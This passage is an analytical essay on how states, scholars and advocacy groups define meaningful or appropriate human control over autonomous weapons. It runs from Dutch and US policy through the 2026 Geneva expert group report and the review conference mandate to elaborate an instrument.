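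The Dutch cabinet considered such a weapon to be under meaningful human control if used responsibly. According to a document from the Eerste Kamer, the Dutch senate, the cabinet reasoned that people choose the targets and the weapon, plan the mission and estimate collateral damage before the launch, and assess the effects afterwards. In the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, the GreenLeft party objected that the minimum should be control "on the loop", where a person supervises the weapon while it operates. The cabinet replied that it already rejected "fully autonomous" weapons, which it distinguished from autonomous ones.

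That distinction has since become harder to follow. In *Autonomous weapon systems: The importance of regulation and investment* (2022), the same advisory bodies urge the government to seek an explicit ban on fully autonomous weapons, and they now want human control at every stage from design to deployment. But they define a fully autonomous weapon almost exactly as they described an autonomous one in 2015, without the words "in the narrow loop". Taken literally, the new definition may mean they now want to ban the weapon they described in 2015. For technical failures, they suggest states could accept strict responsibility, which would apply even to a state that had taken every proper precaution. That might get victims compensated, but it would not make any individual answerable.

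Roff and Moyes also spread control over time, in three layers: before, during and after the use of force. Design, procurement and training belong to the first layer and accountability to the last. Across these layers they look for four elements:

- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent;
- accurate information for the user about the intended outcome, the technology and the context;
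- timely human action, and the possibility of timely intervention;
- accountability to a certain standard.

Unlike the Dutch cabinet, they do not let control in one layer make up for its absence in another. Approving a campaign does not give a general control over the attacks in it. Someone has to make a legal judgment at the tactical level, the lowest at which the law requires one. A weapon may not go from one attack to the next without a human order.

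They insist on this because the legal meaning of "attack" can be interpreted broadly. If a machine can strike scattered objects over a whole region, its owner may be tempted to call the entire operation one attack and judge its lawfulness only once. Every rule would still apply, but to an operation so large that the commander could predict little about what would happen during it. Article 36 adds a rule of thumb that, in equally complex surroundings, a larger area or a longer operating time means less control, although a commander may understand a large stretch of sea better than a small patch of land.

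The weakness of this approach is that it sets no threshold for how much control is enough, a choice Roff and Moyes call political. They are also surprisingly loose about intervention, which may come from "another system, process, or human" and may happen within any period from picoseconds to days.

### A default with exceptions

Amoroso and Tamburrini think that both the Dutch government and its strictest critics make the mistake of looking for one formula to fit every weapon. They propose a default and a way of departing from it. By default, a human must either choose the target unaided or choose from a program's suggestions, which are levels 1 and 2 on Sharkey's scale. States could agree internationally on exceptions for particular weapons and uses, written as "if-then" rules. The "if" part covers three things:

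- what the mission is, including whether it is defensive, whether people have identified the targets in advance, and whether there are people in them;
- where the weapon operates, and above all whether civilians are present;
- how it works, since loitering, machine learning and swarming make a weapon less predictable and count against an exception.

The "then" part sets the level of control. Level 3, in which a person approves the program's choice, could be enough for attacks on military sites that planners have already mapped. It would be the minimum for attacks on people in places such as deserts or the high seas, once a human has confirmed that no civilians are there. Someone must still check whether the people targeted are surrendering or wounded. Level 4 could be acceptable only for purely defensive systems.

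Sharkey had called both levels unacceptable. Amoroso and Tamburrini also reworded level 4. Sharkey's version gives a human "restricted time to veto" an attack, while theirs has a human supervise a program that selects and engages targets, with the power to override it and abort. Their wording drops the time limit, but the operator still has only seconds to act when a missile is seconds away. The new version describes defensive systems more accurately, but it does not by itself give the operator more control.

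They also rewrote level 5, as a program that attacks on the basis of goals people set at the planning or activation stage. They rule this out, although it is close to what the Dutch cabinet had accepted, unless the limits on space and time are so tight that the human is really choosing the target. They allow a salvo of missiles sent at one particular line of tanks, even if the missiles divide the tanks among themselves, but not Britain's Brimstone missile when it searches for targets inside a box that an operator has drawn. The first Brimstone worked only in this way, which the rules of engagement in Afghanistan did not allow, and in 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a version that let a person pick the target with a laser.

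Even the permitted exceptions depend on an operator who understands what the machine is doing. Amoroso and Tamburrini want weapons to present their data in a form people can grasp and to explain the actions they propose. They admitted in 2019 that deep neural networks mostly could not do this. They also want states to tell each other which exceptions they use, and perhaps to keep records of each engagement for an inspecting body.

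### Three weapons

Applied to three weapons, the answers come out roughly as follows.

| Is control sufficient? | Ship's anti-missile gun | Missile sent at a mapped military site | Loitering munition searching a town |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICRAC's standards of May 2014 | No, unless exempt as purely defensive | Only if someone can follow events and abort | No |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Yes | Yes | Only if the operator knows enough to ensure lawfulness |
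| Dutch wider loop | Yes | Yes | Possibly, after careful planning |
| Roff and Moyes | Probably, within tight limits | Yes, while the information is current | Only with human judgment on each attack |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini | Yes, at level 4 | Yes, at level 3 | Only at level 1 or 2 |

The Dutch Goalkeeper gun is the easiest case. It detects and destroys incoming missiles by itself because no crew could do it in time. Destroying a missile violates no one's dignity, and the officer who switches the gun on can be held responsible. The supervisor is a weaker fail-safe, able to turn the gun off if a friendly aircraft approaches but not to assess each shot, so most of the control lies in deciding when and where to switch it on. The exception for "exclusively defensive" weapons may also be too broad, since it would seem to cover Patriot, which killed the crews of friendly aircraft. Limiting the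 exception to targets without people in them would be safer.

For the mapped site, it is hard to tell what level 3 adds. Amoroso and Tamburrini say the operator only has to confirm that nothing relevant has changed. Yet they put a missile that locks on to a human-chosen target at level 1, where it needs no exception. A cruise missile aimed at one building seems to fit both descriptions. If it counts as level 1, nobody has to check the building again before impact, even though a barracks may have become a shelter in the meantime. If it counts as level 3, somebody needs a current picture of the site and has to study it instead of just pressing "approve". The 2026 West Point study gives some hope that trained people do this, but its cadets had formed their own view before they saw any advice.

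The disagreement matters most for loitering munitions. Suppose one hunts for radars, and an hour after launch a crew parks a radar beside a school. The radar still matches the target profile. A planner could have approved the mission in good faith and would have no way to stop the attack. The Dutch advisers warned that uncertainty is more troubling where civilians are present, and that a commander should not use a weapon unsuited to the situation. They might well forbid this mission, but they would be relying on the commander to foresee the problem. Amoroso and Tamburrini require someone to choose the target when it appears, which is the better rule here because that person can still act as a fail-safe. The drawback is that the munition becomes useless when an enemy jams its link.

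### Has practice already lowered the standard?

Scharre's objection assumes that weapons in accepted use are under acceptable control. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study published with the campaign group Drone Wars UK, Bode and Watts (2021) dispute this for air defence systems, which at least 89 militaries operate. They used open sources to catalogue the automated and autonomous features of 28 such systems. They then examined five failures: the destruction of three airliners, over the Persian Gulf in 1988, Ukraine in 2014 and Iran in 2020, and the two Patriot shootings of 2003.

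Bode and Watts found that as machines took over more tasks, operators went from actively controlling the system to passively supervising it. The operators had less to do, but what remained was "impossibly complex", because they had to judge within moments whether a fast and complicated system was right. Bode and Watts call such control meaningless in two senses. The operator cannot deliberate, and what people accept as control has shrunk over the decades. This lower standard grew out of how armed forces built and used the systems, without any government announcing it, and Bode and Watts fear that it will undercut whatever diplomats write into a treaty.

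The evidence for the first claim is better than for the second. Five disasters can show how supervision breaks down, but not how often, and the study doesn't compare them with engagements in which operators caught the machine's mistake. The 1988 case also complicates the first claim, since by one account the computer was right and the crew overrode it. The evidence for the unspoken standard is a catalogue of technical features, which shows what systems can do but leaves readers to infer what officers and officials consider appropriate. The inference is plausible, given that Horowitz and Scharre cite decades of uncontroversial use as a reason to accept these systems.

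Where ICRAC asked for "full" awareness, Bode and Watts ask that operators have a working understanding of how the system picks targets and where it is weak, sufficient understanding of the situation, the capacity to scrutinise the machine's choice instead of over-trusting it, and the ability to abort. They want these conditions in international law as hard limits, and they warn that training alone will not secure them. An operator with a minute to decide might meet them, given a good display and a wider picture of the airspace. The supervisor of a ship's gun, with a missile seconds away, could hardly scrutinise anything. A treaty that adopted these limits would therefore still need an exception for that gun, the one weapon that almost everyone in this debate is willing to allow.

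## "Appropriate human judgment" and other rival wordings

US policy already makes an exception for guns of this kind in Directive 3000.09, which has governed autonomy in American weapons since November 2012 and which the Pentagon reissued in January 2023. The directive does not mention meaningful human control. The current version, the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force."

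The phrase is unchanged from the first version, the US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012). CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank that annotated the new text, called the phrase a centrepiece of the American position at the UN and thought changing it would have been very significant. In a US Department of Defense news story, a Pentagon official described the whole update as "a clarification, not a major change".

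### What the directive requires

The standard is mainly a rule for designers and trainers. A weapon must make human judgment possible, and the armed services must certify that they have trained its operators to exercise that judgment. People who use the weapon must take "appropriate care" and obey the law of war. The directive comes closest to requiring them to exercise judgment when it repeats one of the department's ethical principles for AI, which says that personnel "will exercise appropriate levels of judgment and care".

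The directive accepts that a weapon may select and attack targets by itself, and sets out how such a weapon gets approved. It does not require a human decision before each attack. A commander can exercise judgment by deciding to launch the weapon, after which nobody has to look at the targets it finds.

The directive does limit what may happen after launch. The weapon must finish its engagements within the time and area that the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from an operator. The services must test it against adversaries who adapt, and retest it when its software changes.

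Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before it enters service. Weapons that only attack targets an operator has selected, which the directive calls semi-autonomous, do not need this review. The operator may select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but a model of tank is too general to count.

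The ship's gun is also exempt from the review, because a person supervises it and it defends a crewed vessel against sudden or massed attack. This exemption covers only "materiel" targets, so it would not extend to a gun that selects people as targets. It may still cover Patriot, but the directive leaves the definition of "materiel" to a separate dictionary, and its own text does not settle whether a crewed aircraft counts. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need, but not the general standard.

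The directive leaves open how much judgment is appropriate and when somebody must exercise it. Its glossary defines "operator" and "failure" but not "appropriate" or "human judgment". Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the new version missed an opportunity to clear up such ambiguities. The Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic pointed out that the directive binds only the Department of Defense, so it does not apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad, or to police and border guards.

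### The case for the American wording

The United States explained its preference in a working paper for the Group of Governmental Experts in August 2018. It argued that an operator might control every aspect of a weapon yet exercise hardly any judgment if he or she only pressed a button by reflex to approve the strikes the weapon recommended. Article 36 uses almost the same example to explain why control has to be "meaningful". Both want a person to think about the attack, but they disagree about whether that person must still be able to affect the weapon afterwards.

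The working paper defended "appropriate" as a flexible word, since no single level of judgment suits every weapon and situation. That is reasonable, because an officer defending a ship and one attacking a town face very different decisions. But a flexible standard needs a test for when the level of judgment is too low, and the directive has none.

The two adjectives also differ in what they allow. An official could decide that the appropriate level of judgment for some weapon, once launched, is zero, but it would be much harder to call zero control meaningful. Article 36 thought the two words were equally vague until someone defined them, which seems to underrate its own word, "meaningful".

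### One munition under both standards

Suppose a munition flies over a stretch of road for an hour, looking for one model of armoured vehicle. Under the directive this is an autonomous weapon, since a model of vehicle is not a specific target group. It attacks rather than defends, so it needs both reviews. Once it has passed them, an officer who has good reason to think the enemy is on that road may set the area and time limit and launch it.

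Forty minutes later the crew of one vehicle climbs out to surrender. The vehicle still matches the target profile. The reviewers should have checked that the weapon's design and the plan for using it account for risks to non-targets, but the directive does not require anyone to watch the road.

Article 36's 2013 requirements would not allow this. Vehicles scattered along a road over an hour each need their own timely consideration, so striking each one is probably a separate attack that a person has to start. Adding a radio link and an abort button would not be enough, because the munition would still fire unless somebody objected, as at Sharkey's level 4. Under the directive, that version would be "operator-supervised", and it would still be an autonomous weapon that needs review.

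Suppose the officer has just located a column of these vehicles two minutes away and sends the same munition straight at it. The directive treats this as semi-autonomous use if the officer's tactics make it likely that the seeker will detect only the column. Article 36 would probably accept it too, as one attack on several objects. The two standards lead to the same result as long as a person has picked the targets.

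The directive is stricter than Article 36's three requirements in one respect, because it covers testing, cybersecurity and what happens after a software change, which the requirements do not mention. The omission matters because even an informed operator is a weak safeguard if the weapon is faulty.

### The Senate committee's text

Congress may supply part of the missing definition. On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill. As the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports, the draft would make the department ensure that its personnel exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", and would turn the existing review process into law. It also specifies what a weapon must have:

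- supervision by human operators, with enough monitoring data for them to do it;
- a way to intervene or to end an engagement;
- fail-safes that allow manual control;
- records of the data and logic behind target selection.

Requiring supervision would be a real change because the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon includes weapons that nobody supervises, and the committee's text, read literally, would exclude them. The munition over the road would need a working link to an operator, which an enemy could jam. The records might narrow the accountability gap, since investigators would at least know why the weapon selected the target it hit. But the text does not appear to require a positive human action before each attack.

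The committee urged the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons, and its Republican majority accepted language that largely follows a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The text would also create a repository of failures and near misses and bar AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. The Pentagon's own budget request proposes a two-thirds cut to the testing office that would check whether the weapons work as expected. In June the text was still a committee draft that both houses of Congress and the president would have to accept.

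### "Control and human judgment" in Geneva

In Geneva, diplomats in the expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) had combined the two nouns. Their December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (2025), used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". At the group's last session, from 31 August to 4 September 2026, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, proposed reversing the order to "control and human judgment".

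The new order attaches "human" to only one of the nouns. His proposed paragraph went on to explain that human beings exercise control "directly or indirectly", provided they determine, from the attack's anticipated effects, that using the weapon will comply with the law. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript, shows that delegates thought a lot depended on this.

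Israel welcomed the new word order because the old phrase might suggest continuing human control while a weapon operates. In its view, people can also exercise judgment through the weapon's design, the limits they set and the decision to activate it. Israel also wanted the proviso to require only that the use comply with the law, because requiring people to determine compliance might mean they had to do so for each specific use.

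Britain also supported the change. Its delegate said that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls the law may require, and that human judgment is the critical element. This position is quite different from Britain's 2013 promise that its weapons would "always be under human control".

Pakistan objected that the new wording could suggest that a machine might control itself. Its better objection was that the proviso could let a state meet the requirement by deciding in good faith, before launch, that the attack would be lawful, even if nobody could then restrain the weapon. Pakistan distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, an ability to act. A commander can take every care over a weapon that nobody can stop. The directive's rules for people who use weapons are mostly about care.

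Ireland proposed adding that people must keep the capacity to give effect to their judgment throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore replied that this contradicted the idea of autonomy, citing air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and no human could usefully intervene. Norway, which considered even "human judgment and control" a major concession, read Ireland's text as requiring that people be able to apply a new judgment to the weapon when the law calls for one. It did not read the text as a demand for constant control.

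Norway's reading seems to deal with both hard cases. A ship's crew can apply its judgments by switching the gun on or off. The surrender on the road requires a new judgment, so somebody must be able to call the munition off.

The United Nations transcript also records the ICRC's argument that humanitarian law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. Since 2021 the ICRC has proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users cannot adequately predict, with limits on all others.

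One limit it asked for in September would restrict autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature. A tank qualifies, but a school with soldiers in it is military only because of how they are using it, and they may have left by the time the weapon arrives. This limit would help a commander more than either adjective does because it can be checked before launch, though it would not protect the surrendering crew.

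### What the experts adopted

On 3 September the chair circulated a compromise. Switzerland called it the minimum basis for going further and warned against diluting it, according to the United Nations transcript. The group adopted its final report by consensus at the end of the session and kept the chair's word order. According to United Nations records of the last day, Türkiye referred to "control and human judgment" throughout the text and said it understood the phrase to create no new legal standard and not to require constant direct human control.

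Delegates discussed the result a week later at a preparatory meeting, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. In den Bosch presented control and human judgment as necessary to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict. Italy noted that people may exercise them directly or indirectly. The United States named these paragraphs as one of the group's two main advances.

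The other advance it named was the description of the weapons, which is close to the directive's. The chair explained on the last day that the description excludes a weapon sent at a group of targets that the attackers have determined themselves, such as a particular formation, but includes one that selects its own targets within a category. The munition searching the road is therefore a lethal autonomous weapon system under both the Geneva description and the directive, while the same munition sent at the column probably is not.

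Supporters of stricter rules lost substantive provisions as well as a word. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement of 1 September, asked states to attach "human" to both nouns and to keep a safeguard in the draft under which only a human could change a weapon's targets and mission parameters. At the preparatory meeting, France listed limits on a system changing its own mission parameters among the elements still missing, and Panama regretted the lack of guidance on applying judgment and control in practice. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute.

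By then, only a minority still used the word "meaningful." Bangladesh still asked that human judgment remain meaningful, but the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2026), lists a discussion held alongside the session with "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title. Even so, Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged the report a sufficient foundation for negotiating a treaty.

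### Two years to "elaborate" an instrument

The report is not binding, and it left the next step to the treaty's review conference in November. States already disagreed about that step at the preparatory meeting. Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions or prohibitions. It accepted that human control helps ensure compliance with the law, but wanted each state to choose the forms and methods of that control. The United States asked for several more years of work on how existing law applies, with more sessions and technical subgroups. China, which in 2018 had found the concept of meaningful human control "rather general", supported further development of rules and a mandate acceptable to all.

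Austria and South Africa wanted a mandate to negotiate, and Austria argued that more deliberation would not settle anything. Switzerland also favoured a binding instrument but was open to combining it with political commitments. By the middle of the conference, Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

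Early on 21 November 2026, the 128 parties agreed to launch "the elaboration of an international instrument" over the next two years. AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that the conference president, Julien Thöni, told reporters some countries had objected to the word "negotiate". The United States was among those that opposed a mandate to negotiate a binding ban, according to a Swissinfo report excerpted in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). An "instrument" can be a treaty or a political declaration, so states have yet to decide whether the result will be legally binding.

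The Swiss foreign ministry called the decision a significant step forward, while Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". Both descriptions are fair. States had spent more than a decade discussing autonomous weapons without committing to draft anything, and they now have a deadline. But decisions under this convention require consensus, so the United States and Russia can each block a binding text.
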